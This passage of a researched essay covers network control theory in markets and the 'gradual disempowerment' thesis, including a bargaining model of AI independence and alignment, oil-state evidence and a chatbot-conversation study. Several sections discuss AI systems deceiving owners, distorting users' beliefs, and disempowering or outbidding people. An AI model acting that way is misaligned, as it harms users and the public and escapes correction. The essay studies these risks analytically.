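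The same arithmetic shows which losses make a network harder to control. If a node in the middle of the chain fails, the chain breaks in two and needs two drivers instead of one. If the hub fails, nine isolated nodes remain and need nine drivers, the same number as before. *Quantifying the Importance of Firms by Means of Reputation and Network Control* (2021) applies this test to companies, counting a company as indispensable if isolating it raises the number of drivers. By that standard, the best-connected company in a market can be dispensable for controlling the market, however much damage its failure would do.

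### Which real networks need many drivers

Liu and colleagues applied the theorem to 37 real networks. The table shows seven of them.

| Network | Nodes | Links | Smallest share of drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast | 4,441 | 12,873 | 96.5% |
| Ownership among US companies | 7,253 | 6,726 | 82.0% |
| Web pages at nd.edu | 325,729 | 1,497,134 | 67.7% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 5,855 | 32.5% |
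| Mobile phone contacts | 36,595 | 91,826 | 20.4% |
| Trust among users of Slashdot | 82,168 | 948,464 | 4.5% |
| Contacts inside a manufacturing company | 77 | 2,228 | 1.3% |

The 1.3% for the manufacturing company is a single person. Liu and colleagues found that social networks tended to need few drivers and gene networks many, although two other online trust networks needed 55% and 67%. They had expected the opposite, because people seem hard to control and the purpose of gene networks is control.

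Networks with few, unevenly distributed links need the most drivers. In the ownership network, shuffling the links while keeping each company's number of incoming and outgoing links barely changed the share of companies needed as drivers (81.5%). Placing the same number of links at random reduced that share to 48%. The number of drivers therefore depends mainly on how many links each node has, and much less on which nodes they lead to.

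Denser networks tend to need far fewer drivers. In a large random network whose nodes average k links, counting both incoming and outgoing, the share of drivers is roughly e^(−k/2) when k is large. With ten links per node, that is less than 1%. *Network Controllability Is Determined by the Density of Low In-Degree and Out-Degree Nodes* (Menichetti, Dall'Asta and Bianconi, 2014) traces the effect to the least connected nodes. If every node in a large random network has at least three incoming and three outgoing links, the network needs almost no drivers, however large its hubs are. In one simulated network of 10,000 nodes, adding 12% more links in the right places halved the number of drivers.

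A regulator could in principle make a market easier to steer by requiring isolated firms to deal with more partners. In a loan market this would carry a risk, because one bank's losses can spread to another through the loans between them.

Driver nodes tend not to be hubs because a node with many incoming links is more likely to have one of them in the matching. A node with a single incoming link depends on that link, and if it comes from a hub, the hub can supply control to only one of its followers. The drivers therefore accumulate among the followers. Hubs still matter, since most of the network may take its direction from them, but a controller who acts only on the hubs cannot control many of the differences among their followers.

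The pattern reverses if a hub can treat its followers differently. Liu and Barabási describe a version of the model, due to Nepusz and Vicsek, in which the states belong to the links instead of the nodes, so a node can send a different message along each outgoing link. In this version, drivers tend to be hubs, and uneven networks need fewer drivers. In the example of the hub with nine followers, the hub is the only driver, provided the controller can set all nine of its messages. A bank that negotiates separate terms with each borrower fits this version better, while a news service that sends everyone the same report fits the original. A regulator would have to know which kind of hub it faced before using either model to choose whom to contact.

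### The Italian interbank market

Banks lend to one another overnight to cover short-term needs, and in most countries these loans are hard for outsiders to trace. Italy is an exception because a fully electronic platform, e-MID, covers its whole domestic market in overnight deposits. The platform also admits foreign banks. *Epidemics of Liquidity Shortages in Interbank Markets* (2016) describes records of every loan on e-MID from January 1999 to September 2012, including the amount, time, interest rate, and codes for the lender and borrower.

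Delpini and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of controllability in interbank networks*, looked for drivers in this market, assuming that a bank's willingness to lend depends on its own lenders. Many drivers were neither the most connected banks nor the largest lenders. In the early 2000s, only 10–25% of the top lenders were drivers. The proportion rose quickly when the financial crisis began and total lending fell, but stayed well below 100%.

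The share of banks that are drivers in this market depends on the period over which one counts the loans. Delpini and colleagues found that it follows a power law in the time scale. For a given set of banks, a longer period can add links but cannot remove any, and an extra link never makes the maximum matching smaller. By the minimum input theorem, the number of drivers can therefore only fall or stay the same as the period lengthens. Most banks make no loans over a few minutes, so nearly every bank would need its own input, but most have several partners over three months, so far fewer would need one.

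Delpini and colleagues conclude that policies must suit the time scale on which they are meant to work. This counts against relying on a few key points in fast automated markets, because a supervisor who has to act within the hour cannot use links that only become active next week.

Supervisors still have good reason to use these tools. A banking authority that can influence how fast each bank's capital grows might want to keep every bank's capital above a minimum while interfering with as few banks as possible. The usual measures of a bank's centrality show how much trouble its failure would cause, but not whether acting on that bank would let the authority steer the others. Driver analysis addresses that problem directly, and it requires only a list of who deals with whom, not the amounts, which supervisors often lack. It also yields new information, since in TARGET2, then the euro area's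 main system for large payments, there was no evident relationship between how central a bank was and whether it was a driver. Even so, supporters of the idea in 2013 thought it was probably not ready for use in designing policy.

### How one input can control every node

The counts so far assume that most nodes in Liu and colleagues' data have no behaviour of their own, so such a node never changes unless another node influences it. For example, a bank that had expanded its lending would keep it at the new level until another bank's influence changed it.

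In *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks*, Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2012) object that real nodes rarely behave like this. Proteins degrade and neurons return to rest, each at its own rate. The wiring diagram represents this tendency as a link from a node to itself. If every node has such a link, every node can match itself, so the maximum matching has N links and the number of drivers falls to one for any network. The single input may have to connect to several nodes so that a path leads from it to every node.

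In the hub example, this changes the answer from nine to one. Suppose a push on the hub moves two of the followers, A and B, by the same amount, and by the next day A retains half of its displacement and B retains a quarter. If the regulator pushes the hub by 4 today and by −1 tomorrow, A ends at 2 − 1 = 1 and B ends at 1 − 1 = 0. The regulator has moved A and returned B to where it started, without contacting either. If there are nine followers and their displacements fade at nine different rates, a sequence of nine pushes on the hub can put each follower wherever the regulator chooses.

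The method fails if A and B fade at the same rate, because any sequence of pushes then leaves them in the same place. Liu and Barabási show that giving every node identical dynamics of its own doesn't change the number of drivers, so the hub network would again need nine. When only some followers share a rate, the exact test they describe shows that the number of independent inputs equals the size of the largest group that fades at the same rate, so three groups of three would need three inputs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues studied such mixtures more generally in *Intrinsic dynamics induce global symmetry in network controllability* (2015) and found that a network needs the fewest drivers when the different types of node are equally common.

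This is another reason to worry about many firms using the same AI model. If nine trading firms respond identically to a shared source of news or prices, nobody can use that source to steer them separately. Firms with different habits would be easier to steer separately, although under Ashby's law of requisite variety their differences would seem to make the overseer's job harder.

Cowan and colleagues call the single-input conclusion neither reasonable nor practical for real networks, and they do not recommend regulating economies that way. They treat the conclusion as a reason to doubt that structural controllability is the right tool. They accept that Liu and colleagues' assumption may be reasonable when control is faster than the nodes' own dynamics. A regulator may therefore need to control nine driver nodes in a network if it has minutes to act, but only one if it has months.

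Knowing only the wiring of a network can also mislead. In *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, Gates and Rocha (2016) tested wiring-only methods on models of gene regulation in fruit flies, yeast and a flowering plant, whose rules of behaviour were also known. The methods sometimes gave too few control points and sometimes too many, and often picked the wrong ones. Markets differ from cells, but there is no obvious reason to expect these methods to do better where people write the rules and can change them.

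### The effort that control takes

A system can be controllable in theory and still need inputs far larger than anybody can supply. Suppose follower A retains 50% of its displacement each day and follower B retains 49%. To move A by one unit and leave B where it was after two days, the regulator must push by 100 on the first day and by −49 on the second. Control theorists measure effort by adding up the squares of the inputs over time, and they call the total control energy, even when no physical energy is involved. The control energy here is 12,401, compared with 17 when the followers retained a half and a quarter. Cowan and colleagues describe such systems as almost uncontrollable, and say that in practice engineers treat them as uncontrollable.

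Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015) found in *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks* that, in the hardest direction, this effort rises roughly as e^(N/N_D), where N is the number of nodes and N_D the number of drivers. For 100 nodes, the exponential is about 10⁴³ with one driver, 22,000 with ten and 7 with fifty. These figures omit constants that differ between networks, so they show how steeply the effort falls as drivers are added, but not how large it is in a particular case. If the controller acts on every node, the effort in the hardest direction grows more slowly than the number of nodes.

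A network with ten drivers still moves relatively easily in about ten independent directions. Yan and colleagues found that in real networks with one driver, including international phone calls and airline routes, the effort needed for different directions varied by more than a hundred orders of magnitude. A regulator with a few levers may therefore do well as long as the public wants the changes those levers happen to produce easily. But steering capacity also includes the ability to choose a different goal later, and the new goal may lie in a direction that requires far more effort.

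The route can be as much of a problem as the effort. Liu and Barabási report Sun and Motter's finding that when there are fewer inputs than nodes, the path that takes the least effort is generally a long detour, even to a nearby state. In the example, A ends up one unit higher and B ends up where it began, but both are 100 units higher after the first push. A banking regulator who used this method would have to create a lending boom and then reverse most of it to make a small adjustment at one bank. Parliaments would be unlikely to tolerate that, and some of the banks might fail before the adjustment was complete.

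### Maps that go out of date

Driver analysis needs a map of the network, and some errors in the map do more harm than others. If a regulator's map of the ten-node chain omits one link, the calculation gives two drivers when one is enough. The regulator contacts a firm unnecessarily but keeps control. If the map includes a link that no longer exists, the calculation gives one driver, and half the chain may be beyond the regulator's control without anyone realising. Old maps are therefore more dangerous than incomplete ones. Maps of financial networks tend to be both. They are incomplete because banks deal with one another in several markets, and a platform such as e-MID records only one of them.

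Lin's method finds control points without knowing the strength of the links, but working out what to do at those points also requires the strengths. The pushes of 100 and −49 were correct for a follower that retains 49%. If B retains 48% instead, the same pushes move A up by one unit and B down by one. Liu and Barabási point out that a controller copes much better with such errors if it keeps measuring the result and correcting its inputs. But this requires frequent information from across the network, including nodes the controller does not act on.

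The linear model is a simplification that works fairly well for systems that stay close to a stable state, which markets in a crisis do not. It can also underestimate how controllable a system is. In Liu and Barabási's example, the linear model implies that a parked car can never move sideways, yet drivers shift their cars sideways into parking spaces by going back and forth. They think a general theory of controllability for nonlinear systems may not be feasible.

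In an economy, the policy itself may also change the wiring. The American economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 against the models that governments used to forecast the effects of their decisions. Those models relied on past behaviour, such as how much households saved at a given level of income. But people had behaved that way under the old policy, and they would adjust once they understood the new one. Unlike a room heated by a thermostat, an economy is made up of people who form expectations about how it will be controlled, so the entries of A in the control model depend partly on what people expect from B and u.

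Barucca and Lillo (2015), in *The organization of the interbank network*, studied the Italian interbank lending platform, for example, from 2010 to 2014. In normal conditions its banks fell into two groups, with loans running mainly from one to the other. In early 2012 the European Central Bank offered banks unusually long loans, and the pattern of lending on the platform came to look random. The two-group pattern returned only in 2014. Many lenders had disappeared from the platform, and a very small set of banks had switched from borrowing to lending.

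Barucca and Lillo were not testing Lucas's argument, and cheap central bank money could have changed the market without any change in expectations. Either way, a regulator's 2011 list of driver banks would have described a different network from the one that existed a few months later, and the likely cause was the authorities' own intervention.

### Targets and instruments

Most oversight bodies want to steer only a chosen set of nodes, or only certain totals and averages, which is called target control. A central bank, for example, cares about the general level of prices, not what each shop charges. In Kalman's test for target control, the rank of [TB, TAB, …, TAᴺ⁻¹B], where the matrix T picks out the targets, must equal the number of targets instead of the number of nodes. In the hub network without individual dynamics, a regulator needs only one input, at the hub, to set the average of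 the nine followers, but nine inputs in all to set each follower individually.

The view that control of a few key points is enough is strongest when the goal is to steer an average. Much of economic policy concerns averages, and a well-placed input can move an average by affecting thousands of firms that the authority never deals with. Ashby similarly found that looser goals make control easier. The drawback is also the same, because an authority that steers only the average cannot choose which firms or households bear the adjustment.

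In the 1950s, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen gave the corresponding rule that a government with several independent targets needs at least as many independent instruments. Suppose a central bank's only instrument is its interest rate, and raising the rate by one percentage point lowers inflation by half a point and the growth of house prices by three points. If inflation is half a point too low and house prices are growing three points too fast, the bank cannot meet both targets, because it would have to cut the rate by one point to correct inflation and raise it by one point to correct house prices.

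A second instrument removes the conflict. Suppose the authorities can also tighten limits on mortgages, and each step slows house-price growth by three points without affecting inflation. The central bank cuts its rate by one point, which corrects inflation but speeds up house-price growth by another three points. Two steps on mortgages then bring house-price growth back to its target. If tighter mortgage limits affected inflation and house prices in the same proportion as the interest rate does, they would not help, because the two instruments would not be independent.

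Tinbergen's rule is compatible with Cowan and colleagues' finding that one input can control everything, because reaching a state is different from staying there. In the example with pushes of 4 and −1, follower A reaches 1 and follower B reaches 0 on the second day, but by the third day A has faded to 0.5. Keeping A at 1 takes a push of 0.5, while keeping B at 0 takes no push, so the regulator cannot hold both through the hub. Cowan and colleagues make the same point about engineering, where holding several quantities at fixed values requires at least as many independent inputs as quantities. Public policy is mostly about holding, since governments are expected to maintain low inflation and full employment, not just reach them once.

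### Fewer contacts, but no less information

The driver-node theorem does not get around Ashby's law of requisite variety, because the two concern different quantities. Ashby counted an overseer's distinct responses. The theorem gives the number of places where an input must enter, assuming that each input can take any value at any moment, with unlimited size and precision. Even one such input has unlimited variety, which a supervisor with 20 possible responses lacks. Steering nine followers with different habits through the hub takes nine well-chosen inputs in a row. The regulator has fewer firms to contact but just as many decisions to make, and needs time to make them. In a market where programs react within milliseconds, new disturbances will arrive long before the ninth input.

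The theorems are more reliable about what an overseer cannot do than about what it can. If no path leads from a regulator's powers to a firm, the regulator cannot influence that firm, whatever its budget or ingenuity. If many firms respond identically to one source, acting on that source will move them all together. A single instrument cannot hold two independent targets. These conclusions need little data and remain true under most changes in the details. The claim that controlling a few points is enough is less certain, because it depends on an accurate model, stable connections and inputs as large as the theorems require.

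Driver analysis could therefore help a supervisor more by finding gaps in its reach than by shortening the list of firms it watches. The analysis might reveal a group of lenders that take their prices from a single data provider, or firms that none of the supervisor's current powers affect even indirectly. Hub-based supervision, which concentrates on the largest institutions, could miss both.

The theorem also applies regardless of who supplies the inputs. Liu and colleagues observed that in several social networks a few individuals could in principle control the whole system, and those individuals need not be public officials. A company whose model thousands of other firms consult every day may be better placed to steer those firms than the authority that supervises them, and it can adjust its inputs far more often.

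## The view that people lose influence once institutions stop needing them

Ashby's law and the driver-node theorem concern an overseer's means of control. The third view, named after the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), concerns the overseer's reasons to use those means for the public's benefit. Those reasons may weaken as AI takes over the work that institutions now need from people. The process involves no sudden takeover or malicious machine. The most doubtful premise is that institutions respond mainly to the people they need, and the best available test of it is the record of governments that depend on oil revenue.

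### Explicit and implicit influence

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that large social systems tend to produce what people want, though not always and not for everyone. They think two kinds of influence keep the systems doing so. People exert explicit influence on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing one product over another. Implicit influence comes from the systems' reliance on human labour and thought. For example, a government whose soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd has to consider that risk before giving the order, even if no soldier has ever refused. Implicit influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

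If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken. Companies and governments are already rewarded for some things that harm people, such as addictive content, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff do. A loss of influence in one system spreads to the others. If they all drift far enough from human interests, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues would count as an existential catastrophe.

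| System | Explicit influence | Implicit influence | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Purchases, strikes, boycotts | Firms need workers, who then spend their wages | Firms replace workers, whose share of spending falls |
| Culture | Criticism, education, moderation | Ideas need people to spread them | AI systems create, select and pass on ideas |
| State | Elections, protest, consultation | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials | AI profits replace wages as a tax base, and software does the work of police and clerks |

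The least familiar claim is about culture. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as things that compete to spread, much as organisms do. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits the harm it can do. If AI systems could keep such an ideology in circulation, that limit would disappear. Their early example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models, some of which adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. But people did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney entertaining, so the case is weak evidence that culture can spread without them.

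On this view, competition drives the loss of influence. A company that insists on human approval for its decisions may lose business to one that does not, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, imagines a corporate board that overrules its AI, after which the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. Expectations can speed up the process. Students who think software will soon do a job have little reason to train for it, and employers then have fewer skilled people to choose from.

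### From wages to a government's reasons to listen

Most governments get much of their money by taxing workers. This gives them a financial reason to provide schools, hospitals and roads, and to keep taxpayers willing to pay, because collecting taxes by force is expensive. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens partly because they depended on them for taxes and soldiers.

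Suppose AI does a growing share of the work. Wages shrink as a share of national income, profits grow, and the tax authorities shift towards taxing profits. A finance ministry that used to lose revenue when schools failed now loses little, and a new data centre may bring in more revenue than a new university. Voters may still want the university, but the ministry no longer has a reason of its own to fund it. Ignoring them is also less risky, since a strike or a tax revolt would cost the ministry less than before.

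Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, quote a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε reflects how sensitive the taxable labour base is to taxation. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of GDP when capital's share is 40%, 26% when it is 70%, and under 10% when it is 90%. Governments do not tax at the maximum, but the maximum falls almost in proportion to labour's share.

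Irwin and colleagues propose to replace the lost revenue with a surcharge on the use of AI models, charged per token, the small unit of text by which providers bill. This would do more to protect the budget than people's influence. Because only final consumers would pay the tax, the government would still depend on people having money to spend. But if that money came from state benefits, the government would mostly be taxing back its own payments.

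Redistribution therefore has a political drawback, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. It makes up for people's lost earnings but leaves them dependent on a government that no longer needs them. Similarly, a state asked to police culture for manipulative AI content gains power over what voters believe. Giving voters more direct power over the state would leave it more exposed to whatever has distorted their beliefs. Each system that might correct another is itself under pressure, and companies can exploit the connections between them, as tobacco firms did for decades when they used their profits to influence both legislators and public attitudes.

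The first step in this process has not clearly happened yet. Kulveit and colleagues, using data available in 2024, put labour's share of US GDP at around 60% and consumer spending at around 70%, and describe both as stable. Other measures, including the official one for US businesses, show labour's share drifting down since about 2000, long before generative AI. The clearest recent signal comes from *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

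However, steady wages are weak evidence against the argument. In a simplified projection that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first, because people become more productive at the tasks machines cannot yet do, and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. If this is right, labour-share figures will give little warning, and the argument will be difficult to refute with present data, which is a weakness in any forecast. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking other measures, such as AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

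### Prosperity without influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth while their share of influence shrinks. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and wider audiences for their art than before but little power over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials. For example, housing might become unaffordable even if entertainment is almost free.

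An oversight body would find it hard to act on relative disempowerment. Prices, accident rates and complaints could all improve while it happened, and most regulators have a mandate to prevent harm but not to preserve the public's influence. Society's direction might look fine for years, and people would discover that they could no longer change it only when they wanted something else.

People could lose influence in this way even if every AI system followed its instructions. A bank's model could approve exactly the loans the bank wants, and a ministry's model could draft exactly the rules the minister requests. Perfect monitoring of AI systems' goals would expose any that deceive their owners, which is a serious problem in its own right. But it wouldn't prevent this loss of influence, which results from what competing firms and ministries ask their systems to do. The government receiving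 the monitoring results would also have less and less reason to act on them.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has described another slow route to catastrophe, which Kulveit and colleagues discuss as related work. In her "accumulative" hypothesis, many AI-induced harms, such as security weaknesses and the erosion of economic and political structures, gradually reduce a society's resilience until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, may involve no collapse, and the economy may boom throughout. A society threatened by accumulating harms needs to repair the damage between shocks, which existing institutions could do if they had the means. But repair does not help much if the institutions themselves stop working for the public.

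### A theorem about mutual need

A common reply is that people and AI will go on needing each other, so trade will keep the relationship good for both. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) tests this claim with a model from bargaining theory. Biologists call a relationship mutualism when both partners are better off than they would be without each other.

In the model, people and an AI population divide one unit of resources. Four quantities matter most:

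- x_h is the share people need to be as well off as they were before AI. It falls as AI makes resources more productive. If people can do five times as much with the same resources, x_h is one fifth.
- x̄ is the share that keeps human labour and infrastructure working well enough for the AI to be fully productive.
- θ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its output that it could still produce without human help.
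- α is its alignment, the weight it gives to human welfare compared with its own goal.

The main theorem says that if α is zero, a division that leaves both sides better off exists if and only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

An AI that does not care about people will give them no more than they add to its output. Suppose people need 20% of that output. An AI that would lose 30% of its output without them has reason to leave them that much, but one that would lose only 10% does not. An AI that would lose nothing has no reason to leave them anything. Greater capability alone does not change this, because doubling the AI's output both with and without people leaves the share it would lose the same. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring how much AI systems still depend on people, as well as what they can do.

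People also have leverage if they can damage the AI's output when bargaining fails, for instance by shutting down data centres. They stay above their old standard of living only if the value of their help plus the damage they can threaten exceeds x_h. But the model measures damage as a fraction of the AI's output, so a fixed ability to do damage counts for less as output grows.

Even when a good division exists, people may not get it. In the same example, suppose that a breakdown in bargaining would leave people with half their pre-AI welfare, and that the AI has nearly all the bargaining power. The AI will then give them little more than x̄, the minimum that keeps them useful. Even if the AI depends on them completely, they have too little bargaining power to benefit from it, and their welfare falls from 0.63 before AI to 0.39 on the model's scale.

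Once the AI is fully independent, people have to rely on its care for them instead of their leverage. Mohseni proves that α must be at least κx_h/(κx_h + b), where κ is the AI's output per unit of resources and b is people's pre-AI welfare. With x_h at 0.2, the minimum is 0.76 when κ is 10 and 0.997 when κ is 1,000. The exact figures depend on the units, but the minimum approaches 1 in any units if AI's use for extra resources keeps growing relative to what people need, as Mohseni assumes. If the productivity of resources in human hands rises as fast as κ, people never need the AI to be almost perfectly aligned.

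Mohseni gives two answers to the claim that institutions will protect people. If AI remains a tool, people are bargaining with whoever controls it, and α measures how much those controllers care about everyone else. If AI systems act for themselves under contract and property law, they will obey the law as long as trading with people is worth more to them than breaking it. This incentive weakens as they come to depend less on people. Enforcing the law after that would require either another AI or a restraint built into the AI itself, so protecting people would again depend on solving alignment.

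The reply is sound about enforcement, but the theorem's most important premise is that people will lose their leverage, and it shows only what follows if they do. Mohseni acknowledges that this premise would fail if new tasks for people kept appearing. The theorem also treats all people as one bargaining party, which hides the conflict between those who own AI and those who do not. A further result addresses this by showing that groups able to supply the same thing undercut one another until none gains from the trade, so only a supplier of something the AI cannot get elsewhere has leverage. Controlling advanced chips might let people keep such leverage, but it would belong to whoever controlled the chips, and the rest of the public would depend on their goodwill.

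Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, reach a related conclusion with an evolutionary model. Copies of the same AI model share weaknesses and can fail together, and people then decide which systems to restore. If people favour the systems that have helped them, helpful behaviour can spread even though it uses resources. This works only while people can tell which systems helped and the systems cannot recover by themselves. Checking which systems helped takes effort and largely benefits others, so each person is tempted to leave it to somebody else. People may therefore lose this protection well before AI systems stop depending on them.

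### Governments that live on oil

The models are built on the assumption that a party that needs others less will concede less to them. States that rely on oil income, which political scientists call rentier states, allow a test of this because their governments need less tax from citizens. Political Violence at Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018) sums up the theory as "no taxation, no representation".

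The strongest challenge to the theory came from *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011), which used data going back to 1800. Earlier studies had mostly compared countries with one another, so something else about the oil states, such as their history, might have explained why they were less democratic. Haber and Menaldo instead examined whether each country became less democratic as its own resource income grew. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, eight did, 19 became more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

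*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depended on the period. Foreign companies had taken much of the profit from oil in developing countries until governments nationalised the industry, mostly in the 1970s. By one estimate, the governments' share of profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. The table shows how often countries became democracies. Oil producers are countries with more than $100 of oil income per person.

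| Period | Yearly chance of a democratic transition, without oil | With oil |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

A country with a 3.70% chance of a transition every year has a 53% chance of one within twenty years, compared with 27% if the yearly chance is 1.56%. After 1980, the yearly rate for producers with more than $500 of oil income per person was only 0.74%. Andersen and Ross also object to studying oil states without a comparison group. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but the rest of the world democratized much more over the same period.

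Lall (2017), who filled gaps in the data statistically, also found that oil hindered democracy only after the nationalisations. Bergougui and Murshed (2020), who studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014, are more cautious. They found signs of a curse when they did not control for earlier institutions that favour democracy, so those institutions may explain some of the apparent effect of oil. *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* adds that the theory is about the share of government revenue that comes from taxes, and that poor data have made this hard to study.

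The closest test of the premise examines the reverse case, whether people gain influence when governments lose oil income. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries from ten years before their oil production peaked to twenty years after. Their democracy scores showed no unusual trend before the peak and rose afterwards. Fifteen years after the peak, scores were about 9 points higher on a 100-point scale than the general trend among these producers predicted. The rise was about 13 points for countries that peaked after 1980. In the 27 countries with revenue data, government income had fallen by about 10% of GDP ten years after the peak. Across the full sample, pro-democracy protests increased and elections became more competitive.

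This fits the theory, but a government that runs short of oil money also has less to spend on subsidies, patronage and loyal soldiers. We cannot tell from the figures whether rulers made concessions because they needed taxpayers or because they could no longer afford to buy them off. The distinction may not matter much for gradual disempowerment, since AI revenue could both reduce the need for taxpayers and pay for loyalty. The effect of oil is also modest. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil income explains about 3% of the variation over time in producers' democracy scores after 1984.

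Norway is the usual counterexample. It discovered its first major oil field in 1969, more than half a century after it had given all adults the vote, and it is still a democracy. Its experience fits a wider pattern, since Andersen and Ross report that oil has had no average effect on countries that were already democratic. Brooks and Kurtz write in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development* that some scholars think resource wealth stabilises whatever regime is in place. Guyana is a newer case. Swenson and Schmoll report in *Ballots over Barrels* that a huge oil discovery there has not transformed politics in the way the theory predicts. In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, they see no consensus that a general curse exists, but substantial evidence that oil helps sustain authoritarian rule. Ross (2015), reviewing hundreds of studies, considers the evidence for that narrower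 claim robust.

The oil evidence therefore supports only part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Governments that can do without taxpayers are slower to grant them a political voice, but established democracies with oil income have not, on average, taken that voice away. Norway offers limited reassurance because it saves much of its oil income, taxes its residents heavily and still needs them to work. Every oil state also needs human officials, police and soldiers. AI could replace many of them, so the experience of oil states may understate the danger.

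The analogy can also mislead in the other direction. Andersen and Ross found that oil did its political damage once governments captured the profits. Profits from AI go mainly to private companies, most of them based outside the countries where people use their products. For much of the world, the closer parallel may be the period before the 1970s, when oil companies were often more powerful than their host governments. Governments in that position still have to tax their people, and the greater danger is that they cannot control the companies.

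### What a week of chatbot conversations shows

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the first large study of disempowerment in ordinary AI use, concerns individuals. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the Claude chatbot between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

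They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person holds false beliefs, makes inauthentic value judgments, or acts against their own values. Because a transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. An AI model rated each relevant conversation from none to severe on three scales: whether the chatbot might distort the user's picture of reality, whether the user was handing over moral judgments, and whether the user was handing over decisions that depend on personal values.

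Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two severe forms were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on society and culture, and under 1% of those on software. Some conversations also contained signs that harm had occurred. Signs that people had acted against their values, such as regret over a message the chatbot had written for them, appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that they had adopted or acted on false beliefs appeared in 0.048%.

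Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favorably than average. Companies train models partly on users' ratings, so a company could make its product more disempowering just by giving customers what they like. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who submits ratings could explain the increase.

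The measurements are rough. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The study analyzes each conversation separately, so it cannot track a person over months. Users of other chatbots may also behave differently.

The study by Sharma and colleagues shows very little about institutions. A person who lets a chatbot write a break-up message has not lost influence over a parliament, and a parliament could stop listening to people whose beliefs are accurate. Sharma and colleagues suggest that work may provide a link, because teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If such teams express their members' values less faithfully, important work could serve people's wishes less well. But they did not study workplaces, public offices or elections. Testing the link would require comparing organisations'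 decisions before and after they adopted AI, and checking whose preferences those decisions followed.

### Ownership, representation and the vote

Owning shares in AI companies, or a stake in a national fund, could let people live well without jobs and might also preserve their influence. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such ownership could prevent poverty, but they expect owners to lose influence as AI systems take over decisions about investment and production. They cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that the English landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. In that case power passed to other people, so the example is less alarming than it sounds.

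A better reply is that dividends may be less secure than wages. People work less when a government confiscates their wages, but a data centre runs equally well whoever receives the dividends, so a government could confiscate those with little loss of output. Although wide ownership would give many people a reason to defend their property, they would have to do so through courts and elections, which are among the institutions in doubt.

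AI systems could also represent people by acting as personal delegates that read every draft law and warn their owners of anything harmful. Kulveit and colleagues include such delegates among their proposed remedies. Delegates would help people understand a government that has become too complex to follow, but would not by themselves give people anything to bargain with. In an extension of Mohseni's model, one well-aligned AI is not enough, because systems that leave less for people keep more resources and grow faster.

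The case against this view is much stronger if the AI systems inside ministries, companies and armies also care about the public, because Mohseni's own results allow such care to replace people's leverage over institutions. The disagreement is then about who chooses these systems. Companies will usually prefer AI that is loyal to them, and a government facing an election may do the same. Lawmakers would have to require loyalty to the public while voters could still insist on it.

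The most serious objection is that voting rights can outlast the economic need for the people who hold them. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments protect their pensions because they vote. Many countries extended the vote to people with little property and seldom took it back when the original reasons had faded. Established democracies have also generally survived oil windfalls. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less, with politicians relying on AI to decide which laws to pass and how to write them. They also expect rights to become easier to roll back as governments need less from voters.

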